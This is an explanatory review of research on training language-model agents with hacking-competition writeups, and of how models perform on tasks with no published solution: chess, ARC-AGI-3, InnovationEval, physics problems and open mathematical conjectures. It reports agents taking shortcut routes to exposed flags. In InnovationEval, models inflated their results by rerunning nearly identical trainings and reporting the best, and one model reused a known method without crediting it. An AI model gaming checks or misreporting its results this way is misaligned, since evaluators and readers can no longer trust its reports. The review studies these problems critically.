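Hacking writeups often leave out the failed attempts and checks that made Ren and colleagues' worked solutions useful, and they rarely record the full output of each command. Two projects from 2025 filled these gaps. One used language models to simulate the missing commands and output. The other had agents solve working copies of old challenges, with writeups as hints. Both then trained smaller models on the resulting sessions and tested them on other challenges.

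### From a writeup to a simulated session

Competitions usually offer their servers for only a short time, so researchers often can't run an agent on an old challenge and record what happens. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using the writeups, which stay online, to have a language model imitate the missing server.

The researchers downloaded writeups from CTFtime and discarded those under 1,000 characters, since many only linked to another page. An open model, DeepSeek-V3, filled in missing task descriptions and extracted the flags. The researchers also removed all writeups from competitions that appear in their tests. That left 6,188 writeups covering 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions held between 2017 and 2025.

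DeepSeek-V3 then played two roles. As the competitor, it was given the task description and the available files, but not the writeup or the flag. As the computer's terminal, it was given the writeup and the flag, and it answered each command with the output a real machine might have produced, including error messages. When the competitor kept making mistakes, the terminal could add a short hint, such as a suggestion to look at a file again. Without hints, the competitor struggled to capture flags, which would have left far fewer sessions to train on.

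The competitor had instructions to make mistakes on purpose, work out how to fix them and never mention the hints. So some errors in the training data are staged, and the written reasoning sometimes leaves out why the competitor changed direction.

The researchers generated three sessions per writeup, each with up to 40 turns. They kept a session if it ended with the correct flag, followed the required format and, according to a language model, agreed with the writeup. They also dropped very long sessions. This left 9,464 of the 18,564 sessions.

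### Scores before and after training

Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned several open models to imitate these trajectories. They tested the models on 91 high-school challenges from InterCode-CTF, 192 university challenges from NYU CTF Bench and the 40 professional challenges in Cybench, allowing one attempt per challenge. The table shows success rates for three Qwen3 models before and after training.

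| Model size (weights) | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All 323 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 41.8% → 64.8% | 1.6% → 6.3% | 5.0% → 10.0% | 13.3% → 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 60.4% → 73.6% | 2.6% → 9.9% | 12.5% → 20.0% | 20.1% → 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 65.9% → 82.4% | 4.7% → 13.5% | 5.0% → 17.5% | 22.0% → 33.4% |

The largest model solved 37 more challenges after training: 15 in InterCode-CTF, 17 in NYU CTF Bench and five in Cybench. The Cybench result is the least certain because the model went from two solves to seven. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model solved five, so the larger model's starting score was probably low by chance or because it had trouble with the scaffold.

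The 32-billion-parameter model also outperformed DeepSeek-V3, which had generated its training data, on NYU CTF Bench, solving 26 challenges to DeepSeek-V3's 12. The writeups may have added knowledge that DeepSeek-V3 lacked, since they shaped the terminal's replies and hints. Or training may have made the smaller model better at using this scaffold. On Cybench, DeepSeek-V3 was still ahead, with 11 solves to seven.

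Trained on only a tenth of the challenges, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly less than without this training. Trained on all of them, it scored 73.6%. Using three sessions per writeup instead of one raised the number of NYU CTF Bench challenges it solved from 11 to 19. In both comparisons, the larger dataset probably also meant more training updates, so the gains may not be due to variety alone.

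Extra attempts did not close the gap between trained and untrained models. With two attempts per challenge on NYU CTF Bench, the trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 9.6% and the untrained one 3.0%, and the trained model was still ahead with five attempts. Training therefore did more than make the model reliable on challenges it could already solve once in every two or three attempts.

In another experiment, a model wrote each session in one go, using the same layout, instead of having two roles take turns. These sessions were shorter and contained few errors. The table shows how they affected the 14-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the share of Cybench runs in which the agent repeated the same action three times in a row.

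| Training sessions | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | Stuck in a loop on Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 2.6% | 12.5% | 27.8% |
| Written in one go | 34.1% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 63.6% |
| Written turn by turn | 73.6% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 10.9% |

The model performed worse after training on tidy solutions than it did without that training. An agent that has only seen commands succeed has little to imitate when one fails, which may be why the model so often repeated itself. This fits Ren and colleagues' results for mathematics.

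### Training in real environments

For their second project, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues replaced the simulated terminal with working challenges. They took 658 challenges from a public archive run by pwn.college, a security teaching project at Arizona State University. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the setup files for each, and 650 started and responded correctly in all three rounds of checks. The researchers removed three challenges that also appear in the tests, a narrower precaution than Cyber-Zero's exclusion of whole competitions.

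Agents built on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder attempted the challenges. The researchers found matching writeups for only 150 challenges and gave these to the agents as hints. They removed any flags from each writeup, put the rest in the agent's prompt and told the agent to use it as inspiration without referring to it. Afterwards they deleted the writeup from the trajectory. Two researchers also read a fifth of the trajectories to check that the agent's reasoning did not repeat the hints.

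In a comparison of six models, writeups raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217. If the 49 extra solves all came from the 150 challenges with a writeup, the writeups turned failures into solves on about a third of them. The models were using solutions to the same challenges, so this is not evidence of transfer, but it suggests that many failures came from not knowing what to do.

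Changing the setup between attempts also produced more solves. The researchers randomised details such as file locations and port numbers, and added code that did nothing. Over four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder's solves rose from 169 to 211, and DeepSeek-V3's from 156 to 217. The more plausible explanation Zhuo and colleagues give is that a new setup sometimes fixed a fault that had made the challenge unsolvable. They also say that variety stops agents from overfitting to details of the environment, but neither model was learning between attempts, so overfitting in the usual sense can't explain the difference.

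The agents produced 1,006 successful trajectories on 274 challenges. The researchers removed duplicates and kept at most two trajectories per challenge, which left 486. They used these to fine-tune the same Qwen3 models as before. The table compares the two projects' 32-billion-parameter models.

| Training data | Trajectories | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
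| None | 0 | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| Cyber-Zero | 9,464 | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| CTF-Dojo | 486 | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |

The CTF-Dojo paper reports a gain of up to 11.6 points over an untrained score of 20.3%. The gain is 9.9 points over the 22.0% in the table, which the paper uses when it varies the amount of data.

CTF-Dojo used about a twentieth as much data as Cyber-Zero and came within five solves of it. Real output may be better training material than simulated output. The choice of agent mattered less. Trajectories from Qwen3-Coder alone gave 29.4%, those from DeepSeek-V3 alone gave 31.3%, and both together gave 31.9%. Cyber-Zero still led by three to four points among the smaller models.

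### What a correct flag leaves unchecked

CTF-Dojo's trajectories are "execution-verified", meaning the agent ran real commands and ended up with the right flag. Milner and colleagues object that nobody checks how the agent got the flag before the trajectory becomes training data. This matters more in training than in testing, where an accidentally exposed flag adds one undeserved point. A model trained on the trajectory learns to imitate every step that led to the flag, including a search for exposed flags. That habit could raise its score on other badly configured challenges without making it better at hacking.

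In the test runs that Milner and colleagues audited, 16.2% of flags were unsupported. If CTF-Dojo had the same share, about 79 of its 486 trajectories would teach a shortcut. The real number could be quite different because the models and challenges were not the same.

An agent given a writeup as a hint may go straight to the right file. Once the researchers delete the writeup, nothing in the trajectory justifies that choice, so a model trained on it learns to imitate the choice without the evidence behind it. Checking the reasoning for paraphrases of the writeup won't catch this, because the agent may give no reason for its choice.

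Another weakness of Cyber-Zero's trajectories is that the simulated terminal has access to the flag and can print it even if the competitor's method would not have worked. One published example concerns a puzzle with its own rule for multiplying pairs of numbers. According to the paper's summary, the competitor decided that the rule matched a standard one and confirmed this by testing several cases. But (0, 1) multiplied by itself is (13337, 2) under the puzzle's rule and (13337, 0) under the standard one. A real computer could have exposed the mismatch, but the simulated session ended with the correct flag.

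The trained models solved more challenges on real systems, so they must have learned something useful from the sessions despite such errors. More careful checking is also possible on a large scale. Li, W and colleagues (2026), in *Feyospace-v1*, built training environments for programming, hacking competitions and device software. They kept only the trajectories that passed both an execution check and an audit of their evidence, which left 164,269, about 17 times as many as in Cyber-Zero.

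### Memory from pretraining

A competition's writeups can remain in the pretraining data even after they are removed from the fine-tuning data. The Qwen3 models came out in 2025, and the test challenges date from 2024 or earlier, so the models' pretraining data may well include public solutions to many of those challenges.

The trained and untrained versions share the same pretraining, so memory from pretraining alone can't explain why one scores higher. But fine-tuning can help a model use what it remembers. For example, a model might remember the key step of a challenge but fail because it keeps repeating a command. If fine-tuning stops the repetition, the model passes, but it still relies partly on the remembered step. This kind of gain would be smaller on challenges with no writeup.

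Excluding competitions also leaves similar challenges in the fine-tuning data. Organisers reuse ideas, so a collection of 4,610 challenges probably includes some with nearly the same solution as a test challenge. These would be like the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in other training data. Learning from them still counts as transfer, but only to very similar tasks. To show how far the learning extends, an evaluation could compare gains on test challenges that closely resemble a training writeup with gains on those that don't.

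Memorised answers alone do not easily explain some of the results. Training on the sessions written in one go lowered scores, even though those sessions also contained solutions to hacking challenges. If the models had mainly been storing answers or key steps, this training should have helped at least a little, unless the looping cancelled out the benefit.

### Familiarity with the format

A trained agent may also improve because it has got used to the test's format, not because it has learned to generalise. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 81 papers on agents that test computer systems by attacking them, raises this concern about agents trained on writeups and tested on challenges from overlapping competitions. The survey gives Cyber-Zero's gain as 13.1 points, but the current version of the Cyber-Zero paper reports 11.4.

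Cyber-Zero used different competitions for training and testing, but the formats overlapped. Its simulated training sessions copied the commands and layout of the EnIGMA scaffold, and the tests used an improved version of EnIGMA. A model could therefore gain points by learning to open files, edit scripts and submit flags in this scaffold.

The clearest sign of such an effect comes from SWE-agent-LM, a pair of models other researchers had trained for software repair. The 7-billion-parameter version scored zero on all three hacking tests. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that repair skills don't carry over to security, but they also found that the model failed to follow basic instructions. After Cyber-Zero training, it scored 46.2% on InterCode-CTF. Qwen2.5-Instruct, a related model of the same size, scored 34.1% without Cyber-Zero training and 47.3% with it. About three-quarters of the repair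 model's gain may therefore have come from being able to use the scaffold at all.

Earlier repair training gave no advantage either. After Cyber-Zero training, the two 7-billion-parameter models scored 16.7% and 16.8% across all the tests. Of the two 32-billion-parameter models, the repair model scored 26.3% and the other scored 27.9%.

For the Qwen3 models, the rate of looping gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement could come from better behaviour in the scaffold. On InterCode-CTF, the 8-billion-parameter model got stuck in loops 25 points less often after training, and its score rose by 23 points. Less looping could account for much of that gain. But the 32-billion-parameter model got stuck only about six points less often, and its score rose by more than 16. It must also have improved in some other way, though that could include other habits suited to the scaffold.

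Comparing the two projects also suggests that exposure to the format is not enough to improve performance. Training on a tenth of Cyber-Zero's data, roughly 950 sessions in the EnIGMA format, made the 14-billion-parameter model slightly worse on InterCode-CTF. Training on CTF-Dojo's 486 sessions in the same format raised its score to 71.4%. The quality of the sessions clearly mattered. However, CTF-Dojo's real sessions also show more accurately how the scaffold behaves, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model learned about hacking or about the scaffold.

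### Renaming the tools

Renaming an agent's actions is a direct test for format familiarity, though so far it has been tried only on other kinds of agent. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, replaced the action names with synonyms in one version and meaningless symbols in another, leaving everything else unchanged. Both versions kept a full description of what each action does, so an agent that reads the descriptions should perform about as well as before.

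Four models were fine-tuned on recorded sessions from the same environments in which they were tested. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Each score with new names is the average of the two versions.

| Model | Original names, before → after training | New names, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 7.5% → 30.5% | 6.0% → 7.5% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 22.5% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 22.3% |
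| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.0% → 51.0% | 49.5% → 37.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 50.5% → 55.0% | 47.0% → 40.0% |

Training helped every model when the game kept its original names. With new names, the gain almost disappeared for the smallest model, and the other three did worse than before training. Agents often kept trying to use the old names. Renaming changed the untrained models' scores by less than four points on average, so it had not made the game much harder.

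The loss on ALFWorld is one of the bigger ones. Gu and colleagues report that, across all the environments, trained agents often still outperformed untrained ones after the renaming, so part of what they had learned carried over. Renaming can also make a task harder for a model without this training. GPT-5 mini's score on WebShop, an online shopping task, fell from 36% to about 1% when the names were meaningless.

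These results probably overstate the problem for Cyber-Zero, whose models were tested on challenges they had not trained on. But the scaffold's commands were nearly the same in training and testing, and the researchers did not test the trained models with the commands renamed. Varying the commands during training might prevent the problem, as it did in Lin and colleagues' puzzle experiments. CTF-Dojo varied file locations and port numbers, but not the agent's own commands.

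### Tests outside capture-the-flag

If agents learn general security skills from writeups, they should also do better on security tasks that are not competition puzzles. AutoPenBench has 33 tasks in which an agent must break into a test system. Of these, 22 are artificial and 11 use vulnerabilities found in real software.

He and colleagues describe two trained agents that have attempted AutoPenBench. One, Pentest-R1, learned from 500 expert walkthroughs and then from reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag challenges. It completed 24.2% of the tasks, compared with 21% for the autonomous agent in AutoPenBench's original study. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so Pentest-R1 completed eight and the earlier agent seven, a difference too small to show that this training helped. Pentest-R1 did considerably worse without the reinforcement learning stage, so the walkthroughs alone contributed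 less than the final score suggests.

The other system, xOffense, used a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on 1,000 penetration-testing walkthroughs. It completed 24 tasks (72.7%), more than twice as many as the same model without fine-tuning. This is a much larger effect, and the comparison with the same model makes it more convincing. But walkthroughs often cover well-known vulnerabilities, including some that benchmarks use, so an evaluator would have to check for overlap before attributing the improvement to transfer to new tasks.

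Specialised training can also make small models very good at one type of task. After imitation and reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model gained administrator rights on Linux test machines in 95.8% of attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more than 300 writeups did better than a general model ten times its size on a test of reasoning about attacks. Neither result shows that an agent can apply what it learned from competition writeups to an unfamiliar system, because the Linux model was tested on the same type of task it was trained on, and the reasoning test did not require the model to carry out an attack.

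### The missing control

Existing results indicate that training on writeups probably helps agents solve challenges they haven't trained on. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from security knowledge and how much from practice with the scaffold. To separate the two, researchers would need to train another copy of the same model on tasks unrelated to security. The sessions in this second training set would have to match the writeup sessions in number, length and scaffold, and include similar errors and recoveries.

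Both copies and the untrained model would then attempt challenges from competitions held after all training had ended, before anyone had posted a writeup. Lee and colleagues have already shown how to run agents in live competitions, and Zhuo and colleagues propose a live benchmark as future work. If the untrained model solved 5%, the copy trained on unrelated tasks 9% and the copy trained on writeups 13%, general practice would account for four points of the eight-point gain and security content for the other four. Repeating the test with renamed commands would show whether either part of the gain depends on the familiar scaffold.

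The experiment would have to be fairly large. CTFusion used 176 live challenges. With that many, solve rates of 9% and 13% come to 16 and 23 solves, and a gap of seven could easily arise by chance. About 500 challenges would make a four-point difference reasonably clear, or fewer if the researchers compared the models challenge by challenge.

Separating challenges by how new their design is would also help. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* argues that designs that are currently hard for agents become easier as writeups enter training data. If this is because models learn from the writeups, the writeup-trained copy should gain most on live challenges that reuse a documented design. A similar gain on designs that no writeup covers would be much stronger evidence of a general skill.

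## How do models perform where no solution has been published?

A challenge from a live hacking competition has no writeup yet, but its design may repeat that of an older challenge with a published solution. A task without a published solution is therefore not necessarily entirely new to a model. How much the model can carry over from training depends on which part of the task is new.

| What is new | What the model may already know | Where researchers have tested it |
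|---|---|---|
| A position | The rules, and good play in similar positions | Chess boards with pieces on random squares |
| An environment | General habits, such as exploring and planning | The games of ARC-AGI-3 |
| A method | The problem, the tools and earlier methods | InnovationEval, where agents try to match a recent discovery in machine learning |
| A result nobody has published | The literature, including techniques for similar problems | Physics calculations and open problems in mathematics |

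A task can be new in more than one way. An open problem in mathematics, for example, may also need a new method.

### New positions under known rules

The same rules apply to every chess position, but people have written about only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^43 legal ones. Pleiss and colleagues, whose generalisation ratio compares scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, tested models on 500 positions at each of three levels of familiarity. The familiar positions were common openings. For the intermediate ones, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position that appeared in a database of masters' games. For the random ones, the program put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

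Each model received a position as a line of text and recommended one move without using any tools. A strong chess program then estimated how much the move lost compared with the best move, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). A loss well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the same as losing the game.

The table shows how often the models proposed illegal moves. The GPT figures are for moves written as a start square and a target square, and the others are for standard chess notation, so small differences between companies' models mean little.

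| Model and setting | Familiar | Intermediate | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues consider this their best evidence that models generalise poorly. The same rules apply in every position, so a player who has learned them should slow down in an unfamiliar position but not make illegal moves more often.

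However, much of the increase comes from the 54% of random positions in which the player to move is in check (their king is under attack). The player must then end the check, which rules out most ordinary moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 proposed illegal moves in 21.9% of those positions but in only 0.9% of the other random ones. It could therefore apply the ordinary rules of movement almost perfectly on boards unlike any in a database, but had trouble either noticing a check or finding a legal reply. Weaker models also made more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions when they were not in check. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves outside check, in standard notation, rose from 32.7% in intermediate positions to 51.7% in random ones.

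The quality of the moves also declined. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 9 centipawns per move in familiar positions, 70 in intermediate ones and 287 in random ones. Leaving out the illegal moves lowers the last figure to 186. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves in random positions were no better than legal moves picked at random.

Some of this decline probably reflects harder positions. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised program that learned by playing against itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three groups. Leela had presumably seen few boards like the random ones either, and the study included no human players, who would have been a useful further check.

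Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate reduced its average loss by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in intermediate ones and 65% in random ones. GPT-5 also used about five times as many tokens on random positions as on familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues note that each token therefore brought a smaller relative gain on unfamiliar boards, and suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memory. This conclusion is weak, because anyone who thinks longer about harder problems would show the same pattern. Better recall also can't easily explain why illegal moves in random positions fell from 65.0% to 12.4%, since the model had almost certainly never seen those positions.

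These results are weak evidence about current models. The GPT answers date from autumn 2025. Gemini and Claude answered in March 2026, but at their lowest reasoning settings. Claude also reached a limit of 1,024 tokens on 200 of the 500 random positions, usually because it started reasoning in prose when the prompt asked only for a move and a brief explanation. Excluding the cut-off answers lowers its rate of illegal moves in random positions from 72.0% to 54.3%. An agent that can run code could also easily avoid illegal moves by writing a short program to list every legal one.

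### New environments

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets no instructions, only a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and up to seven controls. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. They also compared the games with each other, and judged a pair too similar if one program could solve both with at most half the code of two separate programs.

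The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each level it completes, the score is

(actions in the human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and evaluators stop it at five times as many. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

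The baseline comes from members of the public playing each game for the first time. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level. Each game they kept is therefore solvable by people, but a particular person may fail some.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. A model that matched the human baseline on the first of five levels and then got stuck would score 6.7%, so these models were rarely efficient even on the easy opening levels.

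Scores then rose quickly. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as reported in TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That run also used an adapted setup. On the standard one, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to two November 2026 posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

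The two setups differ in what the model can remember during a game. On the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. Neither setup gives the model any information about the rules. The 37-point gap therefore suggests that GPT-6 Astra failed on the standard setup largely because it lost track of what it had already worked out, rather than because it couldn't understand a new game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how preserving and condensing the reasoning improved the results of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model with the same problem.

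GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could solve the games. In its notes, the model used its own shorthand to record a game's rules, such as which points on the screen rotated an object or changed its length.

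These scores come from games that ARC Prize has not published, so they are strong evidence that a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment from its own actions. But the games are simple in that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal. A real computer network can change while an agent is working on it, and people may be defending it.

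### What could practice on similar games contribute?

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games as a demonstration. Official scores come from a separate set of 55, which are harder and mostly use different mechanics. A model can't have memorised a walkthrough for one of those 55 if nobody has written one, but its training may have included similar games.

The *ARC-AGI-3* report explains how this could have happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, which were puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, use a program to check the answers, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes that leading models did learn from large numbers of such puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids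 of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had evidently seen ARC data, though this doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score.

Practice on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 could teach a model to use the opening level to learn the controls, to test one action at a time and to record what changed. These procedures would help with games the model had never seen, but they might help much less outside this format. In work by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on one reasoning benchmark raised scores on unseen questions from that benchmark but not on a similar one.

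Preparing for particular games can greatly improve a model's scores on them without improving its scores on others. Before the launch, researchers built scaffolds around three of the public games, and the foundation then tried the scaffolds on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0.0% both times. People had put the strategies into the scaffold, so the result doesn't show what training on similar games would do.

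High scores on the 25 public games are less informative. Agents in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) scored close to the maximum on them. The researchers hid the names of the benchmark and the games, but they warn that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the games. Either model's training data could have included a game, allowing the model to recognise it from how it looked or behaved.

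ARC Prize aims to limit its official results to models that nobody has specially prepared for the games, but outsiders can't check a closed model's training data. Each official test also sends the 55 games to the model developer's servers, which ARC Prize accepts as a small risk of leakage. Another 55 games are more tightly guarded, but testing a closed model on them would expose them too.

It is therefore unclear how much of the rise since March comes from practice and how much from greater general ability. Testing the models on new games in a different format, such as text or sound, would help separate the two. If newer models beat the March models by as much on those games as on ARC-AGI-3, practice on coloured grids could hardly explain the improvement.

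### A method the model has not seen

Evaluators can also test models on machine learning discoveries made after the models' training data ends. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. The test used the discovery of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of training a language model by having it teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on SDPO.

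Each model had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. This meant coming up with ideas, writing the code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. The model had no internet access, but it could use 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI processor running for an hour). Epoch then compared the improvement with SDPO's.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods after similar running times. The method also seems to have been based on earlier work that the model had access to. According to Epoch's full report, Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% of the gain, which is effectively no improvement.

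Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of several runs usually looks like an improvement even if the method does nothing. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 points above the true mean. The models' reasoning included this point. Epoch excluded these gains, but the write-ups would have misled a reader who relied on them.

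By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the test by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning SDPO in the write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the original result.

Remembering the method may have helped GPT-6 Astra, but comparing older and newer models can't show by how much, because the newer ones may also be better researchers. Epoch's experiment with Claude Fable 5 is more useful because it kept the model the same and added the text of the SDPO paper. Claude Fable 5 still didn't reach the original score, so besides lacking the idea, it had trouble carrying out the method. Models that could describe an attack on a cipher but not write working code for it had the same trouble.

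The comparison with people favours the human researchers. The SDPO paper exists because its idea worked, whereas many research ideas fail and never become papers. A typical research team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also make little progress. InnovationEval has so far covered only one discovery, so 15% is not a reliable estimate of how models compare with human researchers in general.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports similar weaknesses in agents given the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. They gave up on dead ends too late and responded unimaginatively when an experiment's design turned out to be flawed. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. These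 reviewers knew the questions well but may have favoured their own approach.

Differences in feedback may partly explain why models do so much worse here than on ARC-AGI-3. An agent playing a game sees the effect of every action immediately, whereas a machine learning experiment can take many GPU-hours and its result may be due to chance.

### Calculations nobody has published

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 physics problems with hard-to-guess numerical answers that nobody had published. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Each agent attempted every problem once with web search and once without.

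| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Many of the problems are altered versions of published ones. One asked for a property of a black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper gave the same property in five dimensions. To solve it, an agent had to find or remember the published calculation, adapt the equations and solve the new ones numerically. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

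Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, with web search, used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, the same kind of mistake as a model that shifts KVN back three places because it remembers the key to FDW. Claude Opus 5.5 made a related mistake on another problem when it had web search, taking the starting values from a paper instead of from the question. Without web search, it used the right values. A published solution to a similar problem can therefore lead an agent to the wrong answer.

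The best evidence that GPT-6 Astra was calculating comes from cases where its answers differed from the experts' reference solutions. The researchers asked the experts to check these cases, and in several of them the experts found errors in their own work. Their corrected answers agreed with the model's, so the model can't have copied those answers from the original solutions.

A few contributors had used AI tools while working on their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that related material reached the models. But such a leak would have to cover a large share of the problems to account for 46 correct answers without web search.

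Memory did contribute in another way. Some problems need detailed formulas from the literature, yet most agents did almost as well without web search. Chandra and colleagues infer from this that the models have memorised large parts of theoretical physics. But the models may have rederived some of the formulas, and a few problems came with the key references. Wherever the formula came from, the agent still had to choose the right one and apply it to a new case.

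The test covers only part of what physicists do. Chandra and colleagues describe the tasks as "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques. They also advised contributors to publish important discoveries instead of submitting them. The researchers report, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents are poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to a more manageable problem when the original is too hard.

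### Proofs of open problems

Famous open problems in mathematics are a harder test than these calculations, because experts have tried to solve them and failed. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the proof was also in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published both versions later that month and described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

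Chandra and colleagues list other proofs from around the same time. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and settled a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the study of how connections form in random networks. In some other cases, the person who prompted the agents had no formal training in mathematics, which makes it unlikely that a human expert supplied the key idea.

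A model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. An obscure problem may have a forgotten solution in an old journal, but this is very unlikely for a problem that specialists have worked on for decades. Models' proofs of such problems are therefore the clearest evidence that they can do more than reproduce known solutions.

Even when no solution has been published, the techniques in a model's proof may come from the literature. Mathematicians also build on published lemmas and methods, and choosing and combining them is often the hard part. A specialist could mark which steps of a proof are standard, which adapt a known argument and which seem to be new. A Lean version of the proof establishes that each step follows, but not where the idea for it came from.

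Mathematics also suits current models particularly well. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics has a huge literature, and a proof checker gives exact feedback. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of how well models will do at work such as machine learning research, where feedback is slow and noisy.

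A list of solved problems also doesn't give a success rate. To predict how a model would do on the next open problem, an evaluator would need to know how many others the model had tried and failed to solve. TheoPhysEval uses easier problems but reports every attempt, so its results are a better guide to how often a model will succeed on similar tasks.

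## When does a remembered solution count as a capability?

A model that passes a test from memory has still passed the test. Whether that counts as a capability depends on what an evaluator wants to conclude from the score. Evaluators commonly use scores to support three different claims:

- The model can do the tasks in the test.
- It can do similar tasks when people use it.
- It can do new tasks, for which nobody has published a solution.

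### What recall does to each claim

Recall doesn't undermine the first claim. A model that produces a working patch for a SWE-bench task can fix that bug, even if it memorised the patch. But hardly anyone needs that bug fixed again, so the claim matters mainly as a basis for the other two.

Memorisation weakens the third claim most, because a model can't remember a solution that nobody has published. Any passes that depended on remembered solutions won't carry over to new tasks.

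The second claim depends on what the model remembers and which tasks it is given in use. A remembered flag is useless outside its challenge, but a remembered attack on a flaw in widely used software may work on every computer that still runs the faulty version.

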